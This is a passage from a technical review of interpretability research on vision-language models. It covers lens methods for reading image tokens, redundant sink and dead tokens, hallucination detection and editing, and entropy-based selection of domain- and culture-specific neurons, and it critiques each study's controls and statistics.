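Still, the image tokens were not random vectors. Of the 35 patches that the team lists for the snowboarder, six have "+++" among their five nearest tokens, which would be extremely unlikely if the vectors pointed in independent random directions. The image tokens seem to share a component, which may have masked weaker content about individual patches. Subtracting the average image token before the lookup would be a simple way to test this.

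### LatentLens on 15 models

Krojer and colleagues asked the same question with a wider set of models. They built nine themselves by pairing each of three vision encoders with each of three language models. The encoders were CLIP, SigLIP (a relative of CLIP that also learns from captioned images) and DINOv2 (which learns from images alone). The language models were OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. In each pair they trained only the projector, a three-layer MLP, on detailed captions averaging 167 words. They also included six published models.

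The reference vectors come from 2.99 million short descriptions, such as "multiple cows standing in a field", in Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs. Each language model processed all the descriptions, and the team stored up to 20 hidden states for each vocabulary token at each of eight layers. An image token from any layer can match a stored state from any of these eight.

The team showed GPT-5 the five words that the lens returned for each token, along with the photograph with a red box around the token's patch and its eight neighbours. A token counted as interpretable if GPT-5 labelled at least one of the words as concrete (visible in the box), abstract (related to what is there, such as a mood or an activity) or global (visible elsewhere in the image). On 1,020 items that the team also labelled by hand, GPT-5's labels matched theirs 84.4 per cent of the time, with a Cohen's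 kappa of 0.68 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

The contextual lens made an average of 68 per cent of image tokens interpretable across the 15 models and all the layers studied, compared with 32 per cent for the embedding lens and 24 per cent for the logit lens. The embedding lens's results depended strongly on the language model. It made 34 to 62 per cent of tokens interpretable from the input onwards with OLMo, 20 to 50 per cent with LLaMA3 and less than 20 per cent with Qwen2. The logit lens made less than 25 per cent interpretable in the lower layers of all nine trained models, but 60 to 80 per cent near the end of the OLMo models.

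The team also tried the tuned lens, which adds a small trained correction at each layer before applying the unembedding matrix. They ran it on the three pairs where the logit lens had done worst and the one where it had done best. The table gives the percentage of interpretable tokens and GPT-4o's rating of each model's caption quality on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Language model and encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Contextual lens | Captions |
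|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 + SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 | 6.95 |
| LLaMA3 + DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 | 4.46 |
| Qwen2 + SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 | 6.77 |
| OLMo + CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 | 6.60 |

The tuned lens hardly helped, so poor calibration is probably not the only reason the logit lens works badly on image tokens. The last column shows that interpretable tokens don't guarantee good captions. The DINOv2 model had the most readable tokens in this table but wrote by far the worst captions.

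Results varied more among the published models. The contextual lens made 86 per cent of tokens interpretable in Molmo-7B-D and 78 per cent in Molmo-72B, two open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The figure was 55 to 62 per cent in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, but only 33 to 35 per cent in the larger LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The team leaves open why these last two scored so low. Size alone cannot explain it, because Molmo-72B is larger than both and scored much higher.

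### How easily a word counts as a match

The 68 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how many tokens would pass by chance. If each returned word has a probability p of passing by chance, and the five words are independent, a token passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵. With p at 10 per cent, 41 per cent of tokens would count as "interpretable". The agreement with human labels does not show how many tokens pass by chance, because the annotators followed the same permissive rule as GPT-5.

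Krojer and colleagues do not report a control with random vectors like the one Schwettmann and colleagues used, but they do report two other experiments that come close. In one, they evaluated the OLMo and CLIP pair after only 100 of its 12,000 training steps, and 11.7 per cent of tokens passed, which they call near-random. This suggests that accidental matches are rare, which addresses the concern that words from picture descriptions fit almost any photograph. But the outputs of a barely trained projector may all land near the same few odd words, which would make them a poor substitute for random vectors.

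In the other, less reassuring experiment, the team trained the same pair to answer only "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object was. None of its nearest words overlapped with those of the captioning model, yet about 38 per cent of its tokens still passed. The accepted words were a few generic ones, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Some of these may be meaningful, since the task is about position, but a word like "background" is acceptable for many patches.

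The test's chance level is therefore above zero, perhaps as high as a third for a model that keeps returning generic scenic words. The captioning models' 60 to 85 per cent is still well above that, but the figures under 20 per cent for the embedding lens on Qwen2 are not clearly above chance. A better control would shuffle the words between photographs, so that the judge sees realistic words paired with the wrong image.

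Between 65 and 75 per cent of the accepted matches were concrete, so abstract and global matches explain only part of the result. If the same shares held for tokens, counting only concrete matches would lower the 68 per cent to between 44 and 51 per cent. This is a rough estimate, because one token can have matches of several kinds. The most common abstract matches were "foreground", "background" and "backdrop".

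Changes in training made less difference than one might expect. Replacing the MLP with a linear projector lowered the figure for OLMo and CLIP by only 0.2 points, from 72.3 per cent, and using single-sentence captions lowered it by 2.5. Training the language model as well raised it by 5.5. But when only the random seed changed, just half of the five nearest words stayed the same on average. The new words were still similar in meaning, so a reading is better taken as a rough indication of the topic than as the exact word a token represents.

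### Input tokens resemble words from the middle layers

Krojer and colleagues found that the image tokens entering a language model tend to be most similar to text hidden states from later layers, a pattern they call the Mid-Layer Leap. If the projector turned patches into word embeddings, the closest matches should come from the first layers, where a word's vector has changed little. In the OLMo and SigLIP pair, most of the nearest neighbours of the input image tokens came from layer 8. In Qwen2 with SigLIP, image tokens from every layer were closest to text from layer 16. All six published models show the leap too, although in Qwen2-VL-7B it only goes to layer 4.

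Their explanation is that a text embedding starts as a word without context, while an image token has been through a vision encoder that combined information from across the picture. The image token therefore resembles a word that the language model has already interpreted in its sentence. This would also help explain why the embedding lens misses so much, since its reference vectors are all words without context.

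Image tokens also change less than text tokens as they pass through the frozen language models. Their cosine similarity with their own input vector often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers, while for text it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. Vector length may be part of the reason. Image vectors are often 10 to 100 times as long as text vectors, and each layer adds its output to the existing vector, so an update of the same size turns an image vector less. For example, adding a perpendicular update of length 5 to a vector of length 100 leaves a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the original, compared with 0.20 for a vector of length 1.

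Fan and colleagues tested the role of vector length by scaling LLaVA-1.5's image tokens to a hundredth of their length at the input. The early layers then transformed the image tokens much as they transform text, but the model did worse at image understanding. Fan and colleagues infer that the projector makes the vectors long so that early layers change them less, which fits their finding that image tokens can skip several of those layers with little loss in performance. But the shortened vectors were also unlike any the model was trained on, and that alone could have hurt its performance.

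### Image tokens that carry nothing

Not all patches are equally worth reading. Fan and colleagues grouped LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens by cosine similarity and found that many were nearly identical to each other and to tokens from unrelated photographs. They distinguish three groups:

- *Sink tokens* have almost the same vector in every image. Some of them originate in CLIP, where they are unusually long, and others go on to attract a lot of attention in the language model. The embedding lens returns fragments such as "igh" and "jav" for them.
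- *Dead tokens* are just as repetitive but attract little attention. They make up about 30 per cent of the total, and their nearest tokens are punctuation and parts of words.
- *Alive tokens*, about 60 per cent, differ between images and lie closer to the word embeddings.

To test whether the repetitive tokens matter, the team removed them from the input and measured the model's scores on four kinds of benchmark. As a control, they removed the same number of other tokens at random.

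| Tokens removed | General questions | Reading text | Locating objects | Hallucination tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| All sink tokens | 58.6 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 52.8 |
| All dead tokens | 58.7 | 37.1 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
| As many other tokens | 57.2 | 34.3 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 50.1 |

Removing the sink or dead tokens did no harm, and removing the dead tokens made the model better at locating objects. For these tasks, LLaVA-1.5 does not need the summary of the whole image that some researchers have thought CLIP's sink tokens store. The control shows that the alive tokens matter more, though perhaps less than their name suggests. Removing around 170 of them lowered scores by only 2.6 points on average, with the largest drop in locating objects.

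The division may belong to CLIP more than to multimodal models in general. Fan and colleagues found no such repetitive clusters in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL, whose vision encoders are newer. Krojer and colleagues observed something related when they plotted how similar each image token was to its nearest text state. LLaMA3 and Qwen2 with CLIP showed two separate peaks, around 0.15 to 0.2 and 0.35 to 0.4, while models with SigLIP mostly showed one. Qwen2 with DINOv2 also had two peaks, so the pattern is not unique to CLIP. The lower peak may correspond to the dead tokens, but this would need a check on the same model.

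An image token can be alive without naming an object. Fan and colleagues checked whether, for patches inside the labelled boxes of COCO photographs, the embedding lens returned the object's label among its top five tokens. The label appeared for only about 2 per cent of these patches at the input and about 10 per cent after the seventh layer. This criterion is very strict, since "puppy" or "fur" on a patch labelled "dog" would count as a failure.

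They also tested how much a single token can hold. They made 70 images, each with one object, character or short string fitted exactly into a single patch, and asked LLaVA-1.5 what it was, what colour it was and how many there were. Thirty of the images showed objects, but the model recognised only six. It also got the colour and number right for five of those six. It could read "Fu", "Ty" and even "Jack", but it usually failed on strings such as "tT" and "gb", which the tokenizer splits into several pieces.

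Fan and colleagues conclude that one token can carry several attributes that the model can use separately. The five successes support this possibility, but they are few, and the test did not fully isolate the patch because CLIP's attention can copy information about an object into the tokens around it. The colour questions show that the surroundings matter. In one image of the digit 9, the embedding lens showed nothing related to green in the digit's token at any layer, yet the model correctly answered "green". It still answered "green" after the team recoloured the digit blue, and changed its answer only when they changed the colour around it.

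### Why the results of 2023 and 2026 differ

Schwettmann and colleagues found no readable content in image tokens at the input, while Krojer and colleagues found it in most tokens. The choice of lens explains only part of the difference. With the embedding lens, essentially the one Schwettmann and colleagues used in 2023, Krojer and colleagues still found at least 34 per cent of tokens interpretable in the OLMo models.

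The choice of language model looks more important. With the same encoders and the same lens, the figure fell to less than 20 per cent for Qwen2, close to what chance might give. GPT-J may simply be another model whose input embeddings make poor reference points, but this is a guess, because Krojer and colleagues did not include it.

Learning without text does not seem to explain why BEIT's tokens were less readable, because DINOv2 also learned without text and its tokens were as readable as those of CLIP and SigLIP. BEIT could still be a special case if it misses fine distinctions between images, which would leave less for any lens to find. Schwettmann and colleagues describe captions made with BEIT as on par with those made with CLIP, but in Merullo and colleagues' scores this is true only of the BEIT that had also trained on class labels, and plain BEIT did far worse.

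The linear projector is an unlikely cause, since replacing the MLP with a linear map made almost no difference in 2026.

The remaining difference is in the grading. CLIPScore measured how well all five words fitted the photograph, and most words returned by any lens are irrelevant. With GPT-5 as the judge, one acceptable word out of five was enough, and it could be a loose association or refer to something elsewhere in the picture. A stricter standard can lower the result considerably. Fan and colleagues' strict label test gave 2 to 10 per cent, while the same kind of lens judged by GPT-5 typically gave averages of 11 to 35 per cent on published models, including LLaVA-1.5.

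The 2023 conclusion that projected image tokens have no interpretable content was probably too general, because it rested on one encoder, one language model and one lens. The narrower claim that image tokens are seldom close to the input embedding of the word for what they show has held up better. Where they do resemble words, they resemble words in context. Running the contextual lens on LiMBeR-BEIT, together with random vectors and shuffled images, could show how much the encoder, language model and lens each contributed to the 2023 result.

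### Detecting and removing invented objects

The logit lens has been the most widely used of the three on multimodal models. Huo and colleagues, for example, use it to track how evenly probability is spread over the vocabulary at each layer. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) applies it to the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL-2B and calls its success there surprising. A text model learns to turn each hidden state gradually into a prediction of the next token, so its intermediate states should roughly resemble words, but image positions have no next word to predict.

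Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, put these readings to practical use. Multimodal models sometimes mention objects that are not in the picture, which researchers call hallucination. For each object word o, the team applied the logit lens to every image token at every layer and kept the highest probability it gave to that word:

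c(o) = max over layers ℓ and image positions i of softmax(W_U · hᵢ^ℓ)ₒ

An object's score is the highest probability its word receives at any layer and image patch when the unembedding matrix, W_U, is applied to the patch's representation. In LLaVA-1.5, with 32 layers and 576 patches, this is the largest of 18,432 probabilities. On 5,000 COCO photographs, the score was generally higher for objects in the picture than for absent ones, in both LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. Using it to flag invented objects in captions improved mean average precision, a measure of how well a score ranks the right cases first, by 22 per cent in one model and 47 per cent in the other. In LLaVA, the patches with the highest probability for an object also tended to show it.

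The team then tried to delete objects by editing the image tokens. They passed the object's name through the language model as text and took its hidden state t. For every image token k with a positive inner product with t, they subtracted a multiple of t:

k′ = k − α · (k·t / ‖t‖²) · t

With α = 1, this removes the part of k that points along t. The LLaVA experiments used α = 3.5, which leaves a component 2.5 times as large in the opposite direction. The edited tokens therefore point away from the object, which is a stronger intervention than erasing it. The vector t is a hidden state of a word, like the reference vectors in LatentLens, not a row of the unembedding matrix.

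Editing out objects one at a time removed 86 per cent of the invented ones from LLaVA's captions, but only 6.9 per cent of the real ones. For InstructBLIP, the figures were 83.3 and 16.2 per cent. Detecting invented objects with the lens and then editing them out reduced hallucinations by up to 25.7 per cent.

This result goes further than reading the image tokens as words, because changing the tokens changed what the model wrote. The direction of the word clearly matters for invented objects. The model still mentioned most real objects even after an edit that reversed this direction, so it must have other information about them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that invented objects are more weakly present in the image tokens. A real object may also be encoded along many directions, with the direction for its name making up only a small part.

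### Readable content that the model does not use

A lens shows which words are similar to a vector, but not whether the later layers process the vector as they would those words. Krojer and colleagues say they did not study how their readings affect the model's behaviour, so the 68 per cent does not measure the share of image tokens that contribute to answers.

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can fail, on a large scale, to use information that their image tokens contain. The researchers asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 photographs. If a model says that a red traffic light is green, the image tokens may never have contained the right colour, or they may have contained it and the model failed to use it.

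To tell these cases apart, Veikherman and colleagues modified the logit lens. They ignore whether "red" is among the top five words and ask how it ranks against the alternatives:

score = share of competing words that rank below the correct one

If "red" ranks 900th but every other colour ranks lower, the score is 1, even though the top five words would have looked meaningless. A small classifier combines the scores from all layers to decide whether the evidence is present. A similar classifier checks whether the tokens also identify the object.

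By this measure, the tokens contained the evidence for the right answer in 84.4 per cent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen's. The classifiers make mistakes, so the team also ran them on images altered to make the object easier or harder to see, and used the results to calculate lower bounds of 77.5 and 61.0 per cent. These bounds hold only if, when evidence is truly missing from an original image, the classifiers report it missing at least as often as they do for the harder-to-see images. Increasing the model's attention to the object's region corrected errors with detectable evidence twice as often as errors without it, which suggests that the classifiers had detected information the model could use.

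The classifiers get the object's location from the dataset, whereas the models have to find it from the question. Some of the models' errors may therefore come from looking in the wrong place rather than from mishandling the right tokens, so these percentages don't directly measure how badly the models use what they see.

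## Activation statistics: neurons specific to a visual domain

The lenses decode whole vectors and do not identify individual neurons. To find candidates for domain-specific neurons, researchers run a model on inputs from several domains and count how often each neuron is active in each domain. A neuron that is often active on X-rays but rarely on street scenes may do something specific to medicine. But it may have no effect on the model's answer, so the counts only help researchers choose which neurons to examine.

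### A method from research on languages

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, developed the counting method for text-only models. They ran LLaMA-2 on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages. For every neuron and language, they recorded the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation was above zero. They used these shares to compute each neuron's activation probability entropy, which is low when the neuron activates mainly in one or two languages. They treated the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest scores as language-specific.

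They then set the activations of these neurons to zero. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, GPT-4 rated the answers to Chinese questions 4.30 out of 10 normally, 4.18 with randomly chosen neurons switched off, and 2.46 with the Chinese neurons switched off. Switching off the French neurons lowered the Chinese score only to 3.69. Related languages were harder to separate. Switching off the French neurons lowered the Spanish score from 3.51 to 2.29, almost as far as switching off the Spanish neurons did (2.01).

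Conversely, raising the activations of the Indonesian neurons to their usual level for Indonesian text increased the share of Indonesian questions that the model answered in Indonesian from 40 to 99 per cent.

Most of the language-specific neurons were near the two ends of the network. The second layer had about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and the last four had more than 1,000 each. *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Kojima et al., 2024) also found language-specific neurons mainly in the first and last few layers, with less than 5 per cent overlap between languages.

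Two controls make the language results convincing. Ablating random neurons shows how much damage any ablation of that size does, and ablating other languages' neurons shows whether the damage is specific to the language being tested.

### The same method for visual domains

Huo and colleagues applied the method to multimodal models, with visual domains in place of languages. For each neuron, they

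1. ran the model on pictures and questions from each domain i and computed the share of tokens on which the neuron was active: pᵢ = Mᵢ / Nᵢ, where Mᵢ counts the tokens with an activation above zero and Nᵢ counts all tokens
2. divided each share by the sum over the five domains: p′ᵢ = pᵢ / (p₁ + … + p₅)
3. computed the entropy of the result: H = −Σ p′ᵢ log p′ᵢ
4. kept the neuron if its entropy was among the lowest 1 per cent
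5. assigned it to every domain in which the original share pᵢ exceeded a threshold

They selected neurons separately in the vision encoder, the projector or Q-Former, and the language model because typical activity differs between these modules. For instance, some neurons in the vision encoders did not activate for any image.

Suppose a neuron is active on 30 per cent of the tokens in the medical data, 2 per cent in each of three other domains and 4 per cent in the fifth. These rates add up to .40, and dividing each by that sum gives .75, .05, .05, .05 and .10. With natural logarithms, the entropy of this distribution is about 0.90. A neuron that is equally active in all five domains has the maximum entropy, log 5, or 1.61.

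The entropy formula printed in the paper uses the original shares from step 1 instead of the normalised ones from step 2. This is probably a slip, since the preceding sentence introduces the normalised shares for this purpose, but it would affect anyone who implemented the formula as printed. A neuron that was active on every token in every domain would have pᵢ = 1 for each domain and a printed entropy of zero, the lowest possible value. It would therefore count as highly specific even though it does not distinguish between domains.

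Normalisation also discards how often the neuron is active. If all five shares in the example were a hundred times smaller, the entropy would still be 0.90. The threshold in step 5 is meant to exclude neurons that are so rarely active. Tang and colleagues set theirs at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, which was 0.515 for the largest LLaMA-2, so it would have excluded the neuron in the example. Huo and colleagues describe their threshold only as predefined. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applied the method to programming languages, notes that its results depend heavily on the thresholds.

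A neuron with low entropy can still be active in more than one domain. A neuron that is active on 30 per cent of the tokens in each of two domains and never in the other three has an entropy of 0.69, lower than the 0.90 of the mostly medical neuron. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) similarly notes that neurons shared by several languages still count as specific if their entropy is low.

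### How many neurons, and where

Huo and colleagues studied the Vicuna-7B versions of LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP on five datasets: VQAv2 for everyday scenes, PMC-VQA for medicine, LingoQA for driving, DocVQA for documents and RS-VQA for remote sensing. They used between 10,000 and 21,000 samples from each, or around 20 million tokens per domain in LLaVA-NeXT. The table shows how many neurons they assigned to each domain.

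| Model and module | Everyday | Medicine | Driving | Documents | Remote sensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, vision encoder | 65 | 233 | 168 | 409 | 465 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, projector | 8 | 13 | 13 | 11 | 20 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, language model | 683 | 915 | 1,536 | 423 | 2,120 |
| InstructBLIP, vision encoder | 94 | 488 | 279 | 916 | 891 |
| InstructBLIP, Q-Former | 39 | 206 | 334 | 175 | 72 |
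| InstructBLIP, language model | 410 | 774 | 1,567 | 556 | 1,419 |

Many of these neurons appear in more than one column. One per cent of the 352,256 neurons in LLaVA-NeXT's language model is about 3,523, but the five counts add up to 5,677, so each selected neuron belongs to 1.6 domains on average, or more if some passed no threshold. A second run kept the lowest 5 per cent, about 17,600 neurons, and the counts add up to 52,278. That is an average of about three of the five domains per neuron, so "domain-specific" overstates how selective these neurons are.

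Huo and colleagues suggest that a domain with many specific neurons is demanding for the model, while one with few has features the model handles in a general way, perhaps because it saw more such data in training. The idea comes from the language study, where English, the main language of LLaMA-2's training data, had only 836 specific neurons, while the other languages had 5,000 to 6,000 each. However, the ranking of the visual domains depends on the cut-off. In InstructBLIP's language model, driving has the most specific neurons at 1 per cent, but remote sensing has the most at 5 per cent.

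In the vision encoders, most domain-specific neurons are in the shallow and intermediate layers. Document neurons are concentrated near the input, which the paper attributes to the simple lines and shapes on a page. In both language models, the number of domain-specific neurons peaks in the intermediate layers, drops sharply, and rises again near the output.

### Three proposed stages

From this pattern Huo and colleagues derive an account of how the language model handles an image:

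1. In the first layers, it aligns the projected image features further with the word-embedding space. Domain-specific neurons become more numerous towards the end of this stage, because the features still contain information that needs specialised processing.
2. In the middle layers, it generalises and understands the features, and the number of domain-specific neurons falls.
3. In the last layers, it produces the answer, and neurons specific to the task become more numerous again.

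The counts show where the selected neurons are but not what they do, so the team used the logit lens for support. At each layer they measured the entropy of its next-token probabilities for image and text tokens. (This is a different entropy from the one used to select neurons, and it is high when the probability is spread over many words.)

The curves stayed high in the early layers, dropped sharply in the middle and rose slightly at the end. Huo and colleagues match these phases to their three stages. However, the curves for text tokens have much the same shape, even though text tokens enter the model as word embeddings and need no alignment with the word-embedding space. A high early curve is therefore not enough to show that alignment is taking place. Huo and colleagues mention a similar trend in text-only models that process languages other than English.

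Their measurements on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT only partly fit the expected pattern. For image tokens, the entropy was 8.27 at the input, 8.38 at layer 11, 3.34 at layer 28 and 3.62 at layer 40, so it rose slightly at the end as expected. For text tokens, it fell from 2.44 to 2.27 between the last two measurements, even though the model produces its answer from a text position.

The image curves tend to lie above the text curves. From this, the team infers that a projected token may be a "sparse mixture of concepts" rather than a single word, using "sparse" to mean that the probability is spread thinly. This may be right, but a badly calibrated lens would produce the same spread.

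Huo and colleagues applied the lens to InstructBLIP's second image token for a satellite picture of New York, and the place names "Hermann" and "Baltimore" appeared among the leading candidates. They take this as a sign that the readings reflect concepts the model has understood. The evidence is weak because neither name is correct, and the chart shows five candidates for each of 32 layers, so one token offers about 160 chances for a suggestive word. A count of place names across many satellite pictures and many ordinary photographs would be more informative. Experiments that remove image tokens or block layers test the stages more directly than either the counts or the lens.

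### Switching off the selected neurons

If the selected neurons matter for their domain, switching them off should harm the model's answers there. The table gives LLaVA-NeXT's scores after Huo and colleagues switched off each domain's own neurons. The number in brackets is the percentage by which the last layer's hidden states changed:

d = ‖H − H_off‖ / ‖H‖

| Neurons switched off | Everyday | Medicine | Driving | Documents | Remote sensing |
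|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 34.4 | 20.6 | 59.2 | 42.5 |
| In the vision encoder | 75.8 (17.19) | 34.3 (30.98) | 24.6 (35.74) | 58.3 (46.75) | 42.1 (49.90) |
| In the projector | 74.9 (0.0) | 34.4 (0.0) | 24.2 (0.0) | 59.2 (0.0) | 42.5 (0.0) |
| In the language model | 75.7 (0.01) | 34.5 (0.01) | 24.2 (0.02) | 59.0 (0.10) | 41.0 (0.02) |
| In all three | 73.5 (17.19) | 34.5 (30.98) | 24.2 (35.74) | 57.0 (46.75) | 38.5 (49.90) |

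The largest fall is in remote sensing, from 42.5 to 38.5. Driving improves by almost as much, from 20.6 to 24.2, and the team leaves investigating this improvement to future work.

The improvement may be noise. Switching off 13 projector neurons raised the driving score by 3.6 points, although the hidden states did not change at the precision of the table. If the last hidden states are the same, the answers should be too. But the settings include a temperature of 0.9, and if the team sampled the answers, two identical runs could differ. The baseline could also be wrong, since all four ablated versions scored 24.2 or 24.6, and InstructBLIP, a different model, has exactly the same driving baseline of 20.6.

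The drop in remote sensing has a similar problem. Switching off only the encoder's neurons lowered the score by 0.4 points. Also switching off those in the other two modules lowered it by another 3.6, but the hidden states had changed by 49.90 per cent in both cases. The measure could miss a small but decisive change at the position where the answer begins. Still, one would want to see the drop replicated before relying on it.

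A rerun on the 13-billion-parameter model gives mixed support. The remote sensing score fell from 54.2 to 50.2 with all the selected neurons turned off, again a drop of 4.0 points. It fell further, to 48.3, when only the language model's neurons were off, so turning the encoder's and projector's neurons back on lowered the score. Remote sensing is still the best candidate for a real effect. The driving score fell from 37.2 to 33.5 after rising in the smaller model, so it is hard to trust either driving result.

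According to the paper's abstract, manipulating these neurons changes accuracy by at most 10 per cent. The largest changes in the tables are a rise of 4.5 points in the 7-billion-parameter models (InstructBLIP on medicine) and a fall of 5.9 points in the larger model. The 10 per cent figure is probably relative and refers to remote sensing, where the score fell by 4.0 points from 42.5, or 9.4 per cent. But measured the same way, the driving score rose by 17 per cent, from 20.6 to 24.2, which is more than the abstract's maximum.

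### Unused information or unimportant neurons?

Huo and colleagues note that the hidden states change a lot while the scores change little. From this they conclude that both models do not fully use domain-specific information, and that the representations in the models' language components are highly generalised.

The LLaVA-NeXT results do not support this conclusion about the language model. Nearly all of the change in the hidden states came from neurons in the vision encoder. The selected neurons in the language model changed the hidden states by at most 0.10 per cent, so there was hardly any effect for the scores to reflect. The simpler explanation is that these neurons contribute little to the model's computation.

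As a control, the team switched off the same number of random neurons, which changed LLaVA-NeXT's hidden states by 8 to 33 per cent. Switching off the selected neurons in the language model had a far smaller effect, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the random neurons came from all modules, including the vision encoder. A fair control would take random neurons from the language model alone.

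InstructBLIP offers better support for the idea that a model may contain domain-specific information it does not need. Ablating its selected language-model neurons changed the hidden states by 7 to 12 per cent, yet all five scores rose, with medicine going from 28.1 to 32.6. But ablating random neurons changed the hidden states by a similar amount, 5 to 15 per cent, and the paper gives no scores for those ablations, so any harmless disturbance of that size might have had the same effect.

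It is not surprising that frequency of activation says little about importance, since the count ignores how strongly a neuron acts. Suppose a neuron is active on 40 per cent of the tokens in two domains, but ten times as strongly in one of them. Its activation probabilities are equal, so the entropy cannot register the difference. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) raises this objection for languages. In Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B, a method that takes the distribution of activations into account isolated language-specific effects better than activation probability did. (The designers of MINER, a method for finding modality-specific neurons, also object to activation probability.)

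The ablations also lack the control that made the language study persuasive. Huo and colleagues switched off each domain's neurons and tested the model on that domain, but they do not report the effect on other domains, such as how switching off the medical neurons affects questions about satellite images. Without that comparison, even a reliable fall of four points on remote sensing would not show whether the neurons matter for that domain in particular or for the model as a whole.

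### One dataset per domain

The comparison also cannot separate the effect of a domain from that of its dataset, because each domain has only one dataset, with its own style of question and kind of image file. LingoQA, for example, supplies several images per question. A neuron that is more active on PMC-VQA than elsewhere may be specific to medicine, to the phrasing of PMC-VQA's questions or to the way its images were prepared.

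The mix of image and text tokens can also create apparent domain neurons, because the method pools both kinds when it counts. Take a neuron in InstructBLIP that is active on 50 per cent of text tokens and 2 per cent of image tokens in every domain. InstructBLIP has 32 image vectors per picture, so an 8-token question makes text 20 per cent of the sequence, and a 32-token question makes it 50 per cent:

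short questions: 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.116
long questions: 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.260

The neuron seems more than twice as active in the domain with longer questions, although it only distinguishes text from images.

The format of the prompt can also distort results. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026), which looks for subject areas inside text-only models, describes a pilot experiment with full multiple-choice prompts. The final hidden states grouped by the answer letter the model was about to give, not by the content of the question, so the researchers removed the answer options. Huo and colleagues also used bare questions to identify neurons, but their ablation tests used full prompt templates, which list options for some datasets and describe the model's role in a car for LingoQA. The neurons that matter under those templates may differ from the ones identified with bare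 questions.

One remedy is to find the neurons that respond to the confounding factor and remove them from the set. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, did this for text-only models, where culture is confounded with language because a text about Danish customs is usually in Danish. They used the entropy method on Wikipedia to find language neurons and on 69 culture-related datasets to find culture neurons, then removed the language neurons from the culture set. On average, 56.7 per cent of the culture neurons remained, so the rest may have been selected because of language. For visual domains, one could likewise remove neurons that respond to question length or answer format.

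### Culture-sensitive neurons

Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, kept the dataset and the prompt fixed. They used CVQA, a collection of questions about pictures from different countries, and divided it into 25 cultural groups, such as Ireland, Japan or all Spanish-speaking countries together. All questions were in English and followed one multiple-choice template. They used half of the questions to find neurons and the other half to test them, and recorded activations only for questions the model had answered correctly.

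They compared five ways to select 1 per cent of the language model's neurons:

- *Random* selection takes the same neurons for every culture.
- *Activation probability* takes the neurons that are most often active for a culture.
- *Entropy* first forms a pool of low-entropy neurons, as Tang and colleagues did, and takes those most often active for the culture.
- *Mean difference* takes neurons whose activation probability for a culture is furthest from their average over all cultures.
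- *Contrastive margin*, the team's own method (ConAct), assigns each neuron only to the culture where it is most active and ranks it by its lead over the runner-up.

For the example neuron with shares of .30, .02, .02, .02 and .04, the margin is .30 − .04 = .26. A neuron equally active in two domains has a margin of zero, even though its entropy is low.

The team switched off each culture's neurons and measured the change in accuracy on that culture's questions and on other cultures' questions. The table gives both changes in percentage points, averaged over cultures. Pangea is a multilingual multimodal model. LLaVA-1.6 is another name for LLaVA-NeXT, and the version tested here uses Mistral-7B as its language model instead of Vicuna.

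| Selection method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: own / others | Pangea-7B: own / others | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B: own / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.19 | +1.02 | −0.50 |
| Activation probability | +0.96 / +1.07 | +1.00 / +0.89 | −2.50 / −2.74 |
| Entropy | +0.56 / +0.61 | −0.74 / −0.37 | −4.43 / −4.44 |
| Mean difference | −4.64 / −1.31 | −4.20 / −1.34 | −1.46 / −0.53 |
| Contrastive margin | −5.52 / −0.64 | −4.33 / −0.72 | −1.39 / −0.63 |

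In Qwen2.5-VL and Pangea, the contrastive margin identified neurons that matter mainly for their own culture. The mean difference worked nearly as well but caused more damage on other cultures. In LLaVA-1.6, both methods had small effects, and the mean difference was slightly more selective. Far fewer of this model's neurons vary strongly in activity between cultures; the standard deviation across cultures exceeds the mean in only 0.03 per cent of them, compared with 12.27 per cent in Qwen2.5-VL.

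The entropy row bears on MMNeuron. In LLaVA-1.6, switching off the neurons selected by entropy lowered accuracy by 4.43 points on the culture they were selected for and by 4.44 points on the other cultures. The neurons were important for the questions in general and had no special connection with any culture. The fall in remote sensing that Huo and colleagues report for a closely related model is about as large and could have the same cause, but nobody can tell without the cross-domain test.

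Entropy may still work for visual domains despite this comparison. Satellite photographs and scanned invoices differ much more than photographs from Ireland and Norway, so neurons specific to each should be easier to find. Zhao and colleagues also used entropy only to form the pool, then picked the most active neurons within it, which may have favoured generally important neurons.

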